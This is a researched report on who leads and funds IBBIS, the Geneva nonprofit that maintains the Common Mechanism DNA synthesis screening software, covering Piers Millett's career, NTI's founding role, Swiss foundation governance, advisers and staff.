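# Who runs and who pays for IBBIS: Piers Millett, the Geneva foundation, its donors and NTI

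## What IBBIS does, and Piers Millett's career before it

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is a nonprofit foundation in Geneva that gives away software for checking orders of synthetic DNA. Biologists buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order from a sequence the customer sends. Someone could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus this way, so before making or shipping anything, many of these companies compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. This is called DNA synthesis screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, conceived IBBIS, hired Piers Millett in 2022 to lead it and launched it in February 2024.

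*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for a small nonprofit to supply the tool, rather than the industry or a government. Millett and Jaime Yassif, who runs NTI's biological programme, are two of its six authors, so this is the builders' own account. No country legally required screening when the paper was written. A company that wanted to screen had to hire specialists or pay for commercial software, while the price of DNA kept falling and the number of orders kept rising. It could not easily outsource the job, because its contracts usually promise customers that nobody else will see their sequences. The industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, publishes a screening protocol but no software, and has no full-time staff. The US government paid for databases and tools, but these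 had strong ties to its defence and intelligence agencies, and export controls limit who abroad can have them. A free program that each company runs on its own computers avoids most of these problems. The argument applies to any free and neutral tool, not only the one IBBIS offers.

That tool is the Common Mechanism, which NTI began and IBBIS now maintains. Its software is called commec. According to Wheeler and colleagues, it screens any sequence of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). It first compares the sequence with a database of sequences known to cause disease or poisoning, using statistical models that also recognise altered versions. It always flags a match to a regulated toxin. The program then searches public databases for the organism whose DNA or protein is closest to the order, and looks that organism up on international control lists. If the organism is a regulated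 virus, the program flags the order. If it is a regulated bacterium, the program makes one more check, because most of what is in a dangerous bacterium is harmless. The order passes if the gene does routine work that thousands of bacterial species share. Some genes from regulated bacteria are neither known to be harmless nor known to cause disease, and the company decides for itself how far to investigate them.

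The designers kept to organisms and toxins that governments already regulate, partly to avoid false alarms and partly because the regulatory lists are the nearest thing to international agreement. Wheeler and colleagues concede that the tool therefore catches only a fraction of the sequences that someone could misuse. Publishing the code also lets an attacker study it. Wheeler and colleagues respond that the models detect a range of working variants, and that outsiders can test and improve an open tool. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (2025), the US standards institute NIST sent a blinded set of sequences to the developers of several screening tools. Every tool scored above 95% on sensitivity (the share of dangerous sequences it catches) and above 97% on accuracy. NIST built the set from current screening recommendations,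 though, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the tools detect AI-designed proteins that barely resemble any known one. Wheeler and colleagues regard such proteins as a critical challenge.

### From microbiology to the Biological Weapons Convention

According to NTI's notice of his appointment, Millett has a bachelor's degree in microbiology from the University of Leeds and three later degrees from the University of Bradford: a master's in international politics and security studies, a master's in research methods, and a doctorate in international relations. He then spent more than a decade working for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975.

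He worked there for the Implementation Support Unit, a small United Nations office in Geneva that serves the treaty's member states. The unit dates only from 2006, so he cannot have spent that whole decade in it. CBW Events' *The 2014 Meeting of Experts* (2014), a set of daily reports that Richard Guthrie wrote for delegates, describes the unit's work. The unit runs the treaty's meetings, helps countries put the ban into national law, and handles the yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, that governments use to exchange information. Its staff also write background papers, and had issued four before the August 2014 meeting opened. They kept a database to match countries that wanted help with countries that offered it, which then held two requests and five offers.

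The unit cannot inspect a laboratory or order a government to do anything. The treaty's yearly meetings reach any conclusion by consensus, as the United Nations' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2013) records, so one objector can stop a decision. The treaty has no provision for verification, meaning checks on whether members comply, and governments have argued about this for years. CBW Events reports that at the 2014 meeting Russia wanted to prepare for new negotiations on legally binding measures, and the United States refused to answer Russia's questionnaire on the subject. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) puts the unit's staff at three and its budget at less than $1 million a year, compared with more than 450 posts and about $77 million at the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. An official in the unit can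 draft, advise and persuade. IBBIS is in much the same position, since it cannot make a company use its software.

Biographies disagree about Millett's rank. NTI's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS)*, a project page, makes him "Deputy Head" of the unit, as does EBRC's *Piers Millet*, a later profile from a research consortium on whose council he sits. NTI's appointment notice says "Acting Head", and so does Wilson Center's *Piers Millett*, from the Washington think tank where he was a fellow. The UN's own papers mostly settle it:

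- In December 2013 his formal title was Political Affairs Officer. Richard Lennane was Head of the unit and served as secretary of that month's meeting, with Millett as deputy secretary.
- Lennane left on 1 March 2014. UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *News from 2014* (2014) then describes Millett as "Political Affairs Officer and Acting Head".
- On 15 May 2014 Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a more senior UN official, took over as temporary head, and Millett left on 28 June.

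Millett was acting head for about eleven weeks, assuming he stepped in on the day Lennane left. "Deputy head" fairly describes his earlier role in the unit, but it does not appear as his title in the UN papers from those months. According to CBW Events, he could not apply for the permanent post while he worked in the unit. He came back that August as an adviser to the meeting's chair, and the permanent post went to Daniel Feakes in November.

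### Students, clients and a research institute

Millett's jobs after 2014 overlap, and his biographies give few dates. When NTI announced his appointment, he was a vice president of iGEM, the director of a consultancy, a consultant to the World Health Organization (WHO) and a senior research fellow at Oxford.

iGEM is the foundation behind an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Millett was a founding member of its safety committee, and later, as vice president for responsibility, he set up and ran the programme that taught teams to think about the risks of their own projects and manage them. NTI gives its size as more than 300 projects by over 4,000 young scientists and engineers from 45 countries; EBRC has more than 350 projects each year and over 6,000 people. Those figures measure reach, and tell us nothing about whether the projects became safer. But the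 work does touch the screening tool directly. iGEM keeps a public registry of the genetic parts that teams use, and the Common Mechanism draws some of its list of harmless genes from registry entries that carry no safety flag.

Millett co-founded the consultancy, Biosecure Ltd. SB7's *Piers Millett*, a conference biography, says it works with governments, industry and universities on the safe and secure use of biology as a manufacturing technology. Neither that biography nor NTI's notice names a client. He advised the WHO on how to fit research and development, such as the search for a vaccine, into the response to a health emergency, and on what new technology might mean for health. He also helped develop the international standard for biorisk management, which sets out how laboratories should handle the dangers of their work.

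At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Millett worked on pandemics, deliberate disease and the implications of biotechnology. The institute studied threats to humanity's long-term survival until it closed in 2024.

### The case for guarding against extinction

In their 2017 article, Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie ask whether it makes sense to spend money on reducing the very small chance that a biological weapon or an engineered disease wipes out humanity. They estimate that chance in three ways because there is no historical record from which to calculate it.

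The simplest is a survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, whose median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic before 2100 and a 0.05% chance from a natural one.

Another estimate starts from laboratory work on potentially pandemic pathogens. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had earlier estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or something equally final, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.

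The remaining model extrapolates from past attacks and wars. Deaths from terrorism and war follow a power law, in which the chance of an event falls by a fixed factor each time the death toll grows tenfold. For attacks with biological and chemical weapons the exponent is about 0.5, so the chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^–0.5, or about 14 in a million. With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that a death toll that large leads to extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 in a million. The same reasoning gives 0.5 in a million for wars.

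To turn a risk into a price they use the formula C / (N × L × R). C is the cost of a protective measure, N the number of catastrophes to expect in a century, L the life-years each one destroys and R the share of the risk that the money removes. The measure they have in mind is bringing health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards for a century, at roughly $250 billion. For L they suppose that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, the lifespan of a typical mammal species, which makes about 10^16 life-years. For R they assume 1%. With the survey's 2%, the sum is:

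$250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $250 billion / (2 × 10^12) = $0.125

That is 12.5 cents per life-year. By the same formula, with R at 20%, guarding against a biological attack that kills between 10,000 and 100,000 people once a century costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. The other models give higher costs than the survey, but all are far below that range.

| Source of the estimate | Extinctions to expect per century | Cost per life-year | Cost if future benefits shrink by 1% a year |
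|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million |
| Power law | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 |

The main objection to estimates like these is that they depend almost entirely on one enormous number, and most of the other inputs are guesses. Multiplying 10^16 future life-years by almost any probability makes the spending look like a bargain. The last column shows that once the distant future counts for less, only the survey still gives a cost below $100,000 per life-year, the usual yardstick for health spending in rich countries, and the survey is the least rigorous of the three. Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit this. They accept that under their more conservative models, ordinary health care would be the better buy for a government that cares mainly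 about people alive now. They claim only that preventing the worst disasters is still better than preventing small ones.

They also argue that uncertainty about a tiny probability should not reassure us, because if the estimate is wrong, the true risk is more likely to be higher. That seems right about N, but it does not support the estimate of R. Nobody has measured how much improving clinics would reduce the harm from a disease designed to defeat them. If the true share were 0.01% instead of 1%, the cost at the cautious end of the laboratory model would rise from $1,600 to about $160,000, removing most of the advantage over guarding against ordinary attacks. The article is best read as a reason to study extreme risks more closely, and it recommends more research before anyone commits large sums. It also recommends that many more people work on the problem of biological weapons, which very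 few did when Millett was in Geneva.

### High-containment laboratories

Millett was already director of IBBIS when he wrote an editorial for the journal *Science* about the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. In these maximum-containment laboratories, known as BSL4, staff work on lethal, contagious agents for which there is usually no treatment, and most wear sealed suits with their own air supply. According to NTI's summary of the editorial, the number of BSL4 laboratories worldwide rose from 13 in 2000 to 69 in 2023, and safety and security had not kept up. Millett asks that every country with such a laboratory have proper rules in force and a plan to prevent both accidents and deliberate harm. He points out that very few countries have a strategy dedicated to biosecurity.

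The comparison somewhat overstates the growth. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) counts 69 laboratories across 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were only planned. The 13 appears to cover only working laboratories. Koblentz (2023) told a US House of Representatives committee that three-quarters of all BSL4 laboratories had opened since 2000, which fits a rise from 13 to 51, still nearly a fourfold increase.

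The King's College figures support him on oversight. Only one of the 27 countries had comprehensive law on dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that others could turn to harm, and most of the planned laboratories were in countries that scored relatively low for governance and stability. About three-quarters of the laboratories with a known location are, or will be, in cities. The report's first recommendation is that laboratories doing high-consequence work adopt the international biorisk standard, which Millett helped to develop. In June 2025 RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* reported that national policies still had significant room for improvement, but it is hardly independent of the King's College report because it drew on Gregory Koblentz and Filippa Lentzos of the same Global BioLabs project.

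## How NTI founded IBBIS and chose its director, 2019 to February 2024

Three years before NTI hired Millett to run the project that became IBBIS, he had already taken part in it. In 2019, while he was at iGEM, he joined a working group on illicit gene synthesis that NTI had set up with the World Economic Forum. In January 2020 the group recommended a shared screening tool and an international body to look after it. NTI spent the next four years building both.

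### The plan of January 2020

NTI proposed a DNA screening tool before it founded IBBIS. In October 2018 it started its Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative, a forum for scientists, companies, funders and officials. NTI's *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*, which draws on a paper from just before the initiative began, contains an early version of the idea. NTI wanted one screening platform that any DNA company could use, for much the same reasons that Wheeler and colleagues gave in 2024. It suggested that an existing organisation, a new one or a network could host the platform.

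Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium already screened voluntarily. NTI said they held about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, a figure from the consortium's 2017 protocol. NTI later gave 80% as the share of the market that companies screen. These are different quantities because companies outside the consortium may also screen, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much of the market goes unscreened.

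In 2018 researchers reported that they had built horsepox virus, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier. NTI's *Moniz Calls on Global Leaders to Work to Reduce Risks* (2020), a notice about that January's Davos meeting, cites this as a sign that someone could make other viruses the same way.

The working group published its plan in the World Economic Forum's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* (2020). A technical consortium, with funding for at least two years, would build the tool and supply it to every DNA company by 2021. NTI and the Forum would gather senior leaders to decide who should oversee the work. The overseer would promote the tool, give it legitimacy, make sure it was secure, and keep the consortium going. The group left open whether the overseer should be a new organisation or an existing one with a new mandate. It also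 admitted that screening was unlikely to stop sophisticated attackers, such as states.

The group had 27 members, who took part in a personal capacity. Eighteen of them, including Millett, were listed at institutions in the United States, and one each came from China, Russia, India, Nigeria and South Korea. Several members ran or worked for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

### The consortium and the consultations

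The Technical Consortium on DNA Synthesis Screening first met in May 2020. By its second annual meeting, in April 2021, it had studied how to check sequences, how to check customers, and how to do both for benchtop machines, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Its members advised NTI, which ran the project. Yassif led the work with one assistant, Chris Isaac, and two consultants, Sarah Carter and Nicole Wheeler, whose names come first on the 2024 paper on the tool. By the April 2021 meeting, NTI had proposed specifications but had not built a prototype, so it could no longer meet the 2021 deadline. More than 20 people attended the third meeting, in May 2022, and NTI (2022) reported significant progress on the software.

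Talks about a new body took place at the same time. On 10 September 2020 Ernest Moniz, NTI's chief executive and a former US official responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile, brought together more than 40 people from the UN system, biotechnology companies, philanthropies, universities and nonprofits. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, gave one of the keynote speeches, according to NTI. On 21 May 2021 a steering group of at least 15 experts met online to advise NTI on the new body's structure, governance and relations with others. In its notice of the meeting, NTI identified the experts only by sector.

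It is hard to say exactly when NTI decided to go ahead. In mid-2021, Hamburg and Yassif wrote in The Hill (*We must take action to guard against future global biological risks*) that NTI was working with the Forum to establish a new entity. That September, Yassif's seminar slides, *Reducing Global Biological Risks* (2021), described NTI as only exploring the option. By May 2022, NTI had named the organisation and planned to launch it at the end of the year.

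### The case for a separate organisation

The formal proposal appeared between those two dates, in the journal *Science and Diplomacy*. Its authors were Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration who had been running NTI's biological programme; Yassif; Hayley Severance, also of NTI; and Alta Charo, a former NTI fellow. According to NTI's summary, they argue that no international organisation has reducing the risks of new biotechnology as its main job, though many organisations treat it as a side concern, and that governments have fallen behind the technology. They therefore want an international body that spans disciplines and sectors, because the people who can prevent an accident or an attack include research funders, universities, companies and journal editors as well as officials.

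IBBIS would help funders set biosecurity standards and universities oversee risky research. It would also work with publishers on how to handle manuscripts that someone could misuse, and draft proposals for governments to require or reward good practice. It would start with DNA screening. Yassif (2022) explains in *Preventing Catastrophic Bioterrorism* that IBBIS would work this broadly because no single safeguard stops everyone, so each stage of research needs one, from the grant application to the published paper. She also argues that it is very hard to deter a terrorist group that wants mass death, and easier to keep it from getting the materials and knowledge it needs.

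Much of the evidence for the gap came from NTI itself. Yassif writes that 94% of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research, a figure from the Global Health Security Index, which NTI produces with Johns Hopkins University. She also cites findings from exercises NTI held with the Munich Security Conference, in which senior officials and experts worked through an imagined biological disaster. NTI recommended a new international entity after the 2021 exercise, when it was already planning one. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but they aren't independent support for NTI's diagnosis.

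The larger problem is that the conclusion does not quite follow. If a job is nobody's top priority, one remedy is to give it to an existing organisation, as the 2020 working group recognised. In 2025 RAND proposed this for the related problem of high-containment laboratories, arguing that a UN body like the WHO is well placed to oversee them worldwide because it can obtain pledges from its 194 member states. RAND also wanted compulsory reporting of laboratory accidents, modelled on the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding on states. A private foundation has no such power. The 2020 plan itself depended on others for its strongest measures. Governments would make screening a legal requirement, and the WHO could write it into the health regulations.

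NTI answered that IBBIS would complement these bodies. Yassif credits the WHO with substantial work on stronger norms for research, and says IBBIS's task is to develop practical tools to put such norms into effect. NTI reported that participants at a meeting in London in June 2022 discussed how IBBIS should work beside the WHO and the BWC. This seems the better defence, because software needs constant updating, and it is hard to imagine the BWC's member states, who decide by consensus and paid for a secretariat of three, agreeing to build and maintain it. Yassif similarly argues in *Jaime Yassif on the need for better safeguarding of bioscience*, an article for *The Economist*, that governments are slow and that NTI designed IBBIS to be agile and willing to take risks.

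The argument works well for the tool but less well for setting rules, and NTI came to describe a smaller role for the organization in setting them. At Davos in 2020 NTI asked for a "global normative entity", and that September it discussed a body to oversee norms and best practices. By 2022 IBBIS was to work "collaboratively" with partners to strengthen norms. NTI did not announce this as a change, but the later wording is closer to what a nonprofit can do.

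The published case for IBBIS only indirectly addresses why the work should not stay inside NTI. The 2020 plan called for oversight by an "internationally recognized body", and rejected a central screening service partly because no universally trusted organisation existed to run it. A US nonprofit led by a former official in charge of nuclear weapons would presumably struggle to win that trust in some countries. Moving the tool to Geneva solves this problem only to the extent that NTI gives up control of the tool.

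### Millett's appointment

NTI announced its choice of Millett as director in the first week of October 2022. Moniz said that Millett brought "tremendous credibility and expertise" to the new organisation. Yassif pointed to his experience with governments, international organisations, industry and universities, and called him a big-picture thinker who could connect scientists with policymakers. His time at the UN and iGEM supports that description. NTI did not explain in the announcement how it had searched for a director or whether it had considered anyone else. The people who hired him already knew his work. He had been part of the 2019 group, and Yassif's 2021 slides credit him as the source of two tables on the BWC's provisions.

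IBBIS did not yet exist in law, so Millett, its executive director, was to start as a consultant to NTI's biological programme and stay one until IBBIS became an independent legal entity. The notice does not include a date for that change or his consulting fee.

His first public event as director was in Berlin on 5 October. NTI reported that he, Yassif and Severance presented IBBIS there to officials from the G7's Global Partnership, a group of governments that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

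### More than a year late

In May 2022 NTI still planned to launch IBBIS late that year, and in June it said again that it would do so within the year. On 6 December it held a breakfast event at the BWC's review conference in Geneva, where Millett spoke as executive director and NTI showed a new video about IBBIS. But NTI's invitation, *IBBIS & the International Common Mechanism for DNA Synthesis Screening* (2022), promised only news of "progress toward launching" the organisation. IBBIS launched on 15 February 2024.

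In its notices from these months, NTI gave no reason for the delay. In October 2022, IBBIS had no legal form and NTI was still developing the Common Mechanism. Either could have held up the launch.

IBBIS gained some outside recognition while it waited. It was one of 70 projects at the 2023 Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation, and one of 10 that the Forum then chose for its Scale Up programme. According to NTI, the programme offers training, resources and mentors from the Forum's network. NTI's announcement mentions no grant. Millett also spoke on the Forum's main health panel, beside people from the WHO and UNESCO. The contacts were probably the most useful thing the Forum offered IBBIS, which had no legal standing of its own, and NTI stressed the access to senior people in government and business.

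### The launch in Munich

NTI launched IBBIS at the Literaturhaus in Munich, at an official side event of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political leaders and defence officials. NTI (2024) described it as an independent organisation "to be headquartered in Geneva", with Millett as its first executive director. Philanthropic donors, whom NTI did not name in the release, had covered the initial running costs. NTI expected IBBIS to expand beyond DNA screening within three years. Possible next steps, already included in the *Science and Diplomacy* proposal, were helping funders and publishers handle dual-use research and supporting governments.

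The only finished product was the Common Mechanism, which NTI said was available in February 2024. The Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis* dates the launch of the free, open-source package to May 2024. Perhaps companies could get the tool in February and the public could download it only in May, but neither organisation explains the difference. Even the February date was more than two years after the working group's deadline.

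NTI also called IBBIS the first organisation of its kind. Ravelo (2024), in *New firm to fight biosecurity threats*, a report for the development news site Devex, wrote more cautiously that IBBIS "claims" to be the first international organisation dedicated to strengthening biosecurity governance. The claim depends on the word "dedicated", since biosecurity had for years been one part of the WHO's and the BWC's work. IBBIS is also not an international organisation in the usual diplomatic sense of a body that states create by treaty, since no state founded it.

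At the launch IBBIS had an international advisory group of 13 people:

- **Asia and the Middle East:** Nisreen AL-Hmoud (Jordan), Aamer Ikram (Pakistan), Irma Makalinao (Philippines), Suryesh Namdeo (India), Harawati Sudoyo (Indonesia) and Weiwen Zhang (China)
- **Europe and the Caucasus:** Lela Bakanidze (Georgia), Rik Bleijs (Netherlands) and Angela Kane (Germany)
- **The Americas:** Luis Carrera and Genya Dana (both United States) and O'Neil Hamilton (Jamaica)
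- **Africa:** Talkmore Maruta (Zambia)

This group was much more international than the one behind the 2020 plan. Two of its 13 members were from the United States, compared with two-thirds of the earlier group, and none were from Russia. It had a tie to NTI through Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, who had been a senior adviser there while NTI was setting up IBBIS. The group's role was to advise, and NTI did not name a governing board for IBBIS in its release.

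## The Geneva foundation since June 2024: board, advisers, staff and ties to NTI

IBBIS did not yet exist in law when NTI launched it in February 2024. StiftungSchweiz's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) Foundation*, an entry in an online directory of foundations, dates its first notice in the Swiss official gazette to 20 June 2024. A Swiss foundation becomes a legal person only when it enters the commercial register, and the gazette publishes the entry a few days later. Millett's consultancy with NTI was to last until IBBIS legally existed, so it presumably ran for about four months after the launch. The Common Mechanism software went public in May 2024, a month before IBBIS could own anything, so it must have belonged to somebody else at that point, most likely NTI. Ownership matters less here than it would for a commercial product, because the code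 is open source and anyone may copy and change it.

### How a Swiss foundation works

Under the Swiss Civil Code, a foundation is money or other property that a founder sets aside for a stated purpose. It has no owners, and no members who could vote its leaders out. The founder writes the purpose into a deed, which normally also says who will run the foundation and how they are chosen. A board makes the important decisions and can hire a director for the daily work, as IBBIS has done.

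An auditor checks the accounts. The board usually chooses the auditor, but has to choose an outsider. For example, International Baccalaureate's *Acte de fondation* (2024), the deed of the Swiss foundation behind the school diploma, requires an external, independent auditor. A public authority supervises the board, usually a federal office if the foundation works nationally or internationally and a cantonal one if its work is local. The supervisor makes sure the board spends the assets on the purpose in the deed, and can remove board members who seriously fail in their duties. It does not judge whether the work is any good, or whether the directors are too close to a donor. The supervisor sees the yearly accounts, but most foundations do not have to publish them.

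Founders of a charitable foundation cannot easily get their money back. IHEID, a graduate university in Geneva that is also a foundation, can dissolve only for reasons set out in law, and only if three-quarters of its board and the supervisor agree (IHEID 2020). Its assets must then go to a tax-exempt institution with a similar purpose, and its statutes rule out returning them to the founders. IBBIS's deed may differ in detail, but a charitable foundation generally needs terms like these to get a tax exemption.

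A founder can still keep some power, and this part of the law is the most relevant to NTI. The deed may let the founder appoint some or all of the directors, and it may reserve the founder's right to have the purpose changed later. The founder has to wait ten years to use that right, and if the founder is an organisation, the right lapses 20 years after the foundation began. An organisation that set up a foundation in 2024 could therefore use it from 2034 to 2044. If the foundation is charitable, its new purpose would have to be charitable too. Founders can also complain to the supervisor if a board breaks the law or the deed, as can former directors and some others with an interest in the matter.

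### What the register shows about IBBIS

IBBIS has the Swiss company number CHE-182.748.080. The main part of its purpose, which StiftungSchweiz gives in French, is to protect science and to reduce the risk of catastrophes that could result from deliberate abuse or accidental misuse of bioscience and biotechnology. This closely follows the aim on NTI's project page, to reduce "the risk of accidental misuse or deliberate abuse of modern bioscience and biotechnology". The foundation's purpose therefore includes NTI's view of the problem, and the board cannot replace that view on its own authority.

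The purpose is also so wide that almost any project on biological risk would fit. There is no mention of DNA in this part of it, so the directors could move into research funding, publishing or laboratory safety, as NTI hoped they would, without amending the purpose. A wide purpose leaves more to the directors' judgement and gives the supervisor fewer limits to enforce.

The directory StiftungSchweiz classes IBBIS as a "grant-giving foundation", although IBBIS is known for software and standards, and grant-giving is not a visible part of its work. The label may only reflect how the directory sorts its entries.

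It is not clear who the founder is, and StiftungSchweiz's open listing does not identify one. NTI writes that it "established" IBBIS with international partners and set up its headquarters in Geneva. But under Swiss law the founder is whoever made the deed and put up the first assets, which could be NTI, another donor or an individual such as Millett. The founder holds any rights that the deed reserves.

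It does not name the directors there either. NTI's launch notice and Longterm Wiki's *IBBIS (International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science)*, a reference page from February 2026 that lists staff and advisers in some detail, also omit them. The names should be public, because Swiss register entries normally give each board member's name, place of origin and home, and state whether that person can sign for the foundation alone or only together with someone else. If two people must sign, Millett could not commit the foundation by himself. Without IBBIS's entries, this report cannot identify its directors, signing rules or auditor. The federal authority in Bern probably supervises the foundation, because its purpose is international.

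The gazette carried two more notices about IBBIS, on 30 September 2024 and 31 March 2025. Foundations have to register changes to their board, signatories, auditor or address, and the register also records which authority supervises them. The September notice, three months after the first, could mean that the supervisor had formally taken charge or that a director had left.

### The advisers

The advisory board is separate from the board of directors and has no power over the budget or Millett's job. It had 13 members at the launch and 12 in April 2026.

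One of the original members, O'Neil Hamilton, became deputy director. Longterm Wiki's staff list for February 2026 does not include him, so he may have taken the post that spring, unless the list was already out of date. The wiki is not always reliable. For example, it dates IBBIS's selection for the Paris Peace Forum's Scale Up programme to 2025, although the Forum chose IBBIS before the 2024 launch. Its list of the advisers' countries is still useful for comparison.

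| Region | Launch, February 2024 | Longterm Wiki, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Middle East | China, India, Indonesia, Jordan, Pakistan, Philippines | India, Indonesia, Jordan, Pakistan, Philippines |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Georgia, Germany, Netherlands | Georgia, Germany, Netherlands |
| The Americas | Jamaica, United States | Trinidad and Tobago, United States |
| Africa | Zambia | South Africa |

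Nine of the 12 original countries remain on the list. Iqbal Parker, a professor of medical biochemistry at the University of Cape Town, has joined. Weiwen Zhang of China and Talkmore Maruta of Zambia have probably left, since their countries are no longer listed. The entry for Trinidad and Tobago could be a new member, or it could be Hamilton, listed under a different country before he joined the staff.

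IBBIS now seems to have no adviser from China, which matters more than the other losses. China has a large DNA synthesis industry, and one reason for putting IBBIS in Geneva was to offer a tool that companies could trust whatever their government's relations with the United States. An adviser from China could not have guaranteed that trust. There may be an ordinary explanation for the absence, such as the end of a term.

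Several advisers come from laboratory biosafety, the work of preventing accidents and escapes. Luis Ochoa Carrera has led biosafety associations in Mexico and the United States and sat on the 2023–2026 board of the International Federation of Biosafety Associations (IFBA), which lists him as president of ABSA International. Aamer Ikram has chaired IFBA's board, and IFBA also describes him as president of Pakistan's biosafety association. Suryesh Namdeo works on policy and leads a Bio-Responsibility Initiative project in India that includes research, training and science diplomacy (*Team*, 2026).

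These people can give IBBIS access to laboratories and ministries, and Angela Kane can do the same at the UN. They seem less suited to advise on the costs and false alarms of screening at a company that sells DNA, which several members of the 2020 working group knew first-hand. IBBIS gets that advice from a standards consortium that includes people from industry.

### The staff

Longterm Wiki lists ten people at IBBIS, including fellows and a consultant, in at least eight countries. Only the senior bioinformatics engineer, Manu Shivakumara, is listed in Switzerland, while Millett is listed in the United Kingdom. Geneva is the legal seat and gives IBBIS an address near the WHO and the BWC's meetings, but most of the work evidently happens elsewhere.

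Millett was executive director in April 2026, with Hamilton as his deputy. Undated EBRC and NTI pages also give Millett that title. The latest clear information on the other senior posts is from April, so it is not firm evidence of who held them in December. The wiki lists Thomas Collin Lefebvre as programme manager.

Tessa Alexanian leads the work on the Common Mechanism. She spent four years on laboratory automation at the biotechnology company Zymergen and two as safety and security officer at iGEM, where Millett ran the responsibility programme. Shivakumara and another engineer, Michael Barnett, work in bioinformatics, the use of software to analyse biological data such as DNA sequences. Lucas Boldrini is a technical consultant. This is a small group to maintain a security tool for companies around the world, particularly since the databases and control lists it depends on keep changing.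 Outsiders can help because the code is open, but somebody at IBBIS still has to decide which changes to accept.

Alexanian may have since moved. In November, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) set out the plans of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The byline lists the third author only as "Tessa", and a shared first name is not enough to identify her as Alexanian.

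Sophie Peresson leads on international standards. In November 2025, in Singapore, IBBIS launched the DNA Screening Standards Consortium, with about 30 experts from industry, universities, governments, standards bodies and civil society. The consortium is to write a guide to applying ISO 20688-2, an international standard for gene synthesis that covers biosecurity. The guide will include templates and training tools so that companies know how to handle orders. A sister group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, began in October 2025 at an iGEM conference in Paris and works on which sequences should cause concern.

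The standards work addresses a weakness in the older screening figures. According to Longterm Wiki, IBBIS found that only 15% of synthetic DNA providers screen for sequences of concern. NTI's figure of 80% was a share of the market. Both can be true if the largest companies screen and many small ones do not. Small companies are also the most likely to need free software and a ready-made procedure. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. That would be a very large change in about three years, because the target is a share of companies rather than sales and includes the makers of benchtop machines.

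They also want enough secrecy that an attacker cannot easily find out which companies might let a dangerous order through. This is hard to reconcile with another IBBIS project, an online map of where providers are, how they screen and which policies apply to them. The map covers policies in more than 60 countries and could show governments where the gaps are. If it identifies individual companies that do not screen, it could also help an attacker find them. A board should settle questions like how much detail to publish, so it would help to know who the directors are.

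Rassin Lababidi is a third technical lead, whose field the wiki does not list. Mayra Ameneiros is a senior fellow, and Edyth Parker holds a Biosecurity Game Changers fellowship, a year-long leadership programme for early- and mid-career people from the Global South. IBBIS runs the programme with Brown University's Pandemic Center, several health organisations and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, where Millett once worked. The first class had eight fellows, so a fellow on the staff page may not be a permanent employee.

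### NTI after the launch

On its project page, NTI treats the creation of IBBIS as finished work. The news and events listed there end with the launch in Munich, and the page describes no continuing role for NTI in running the foundation. NTI has continued to work on DNA screening, however. Its *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend a new screening policy for federally funded science to everyone else. IBBIS has pressed for something similar in Europe, asking the European Commission to phase in enforceable screening standards under the planned EU Biotech Act and to link compliance to licences and research funding.

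This agreement is weak evidence of close ties to NTI, because IBBIS inherited NTI's analysis of the problem along with its software, and others in the field, such as Monrad and colleagues, also want screening to become near-universal. The names on IBBIS's projects are better evidence. Four organisations endorsed its submission to the Commission, namely the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the European Synthetic Biology Society, Pandemic Action Network and Pour Demain Belgium. NTI was not among them, nor is it on Longterm Wiki's list of partners in the fellowship. By 2025, then, IBBIS could find allies without NTI, although Peresson is a member of two of the endorsing groups.

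Some personal ties to NTI remain. Kane, a former senior adviser to NTI, was still an adviser to IBBIS in February 2026. Margaret Hamburg co-wrote the proposal to create IBBIS. Longterm Wiki quotes her calling IBBIS "a necessary institution", but does not mention her time at NTI.

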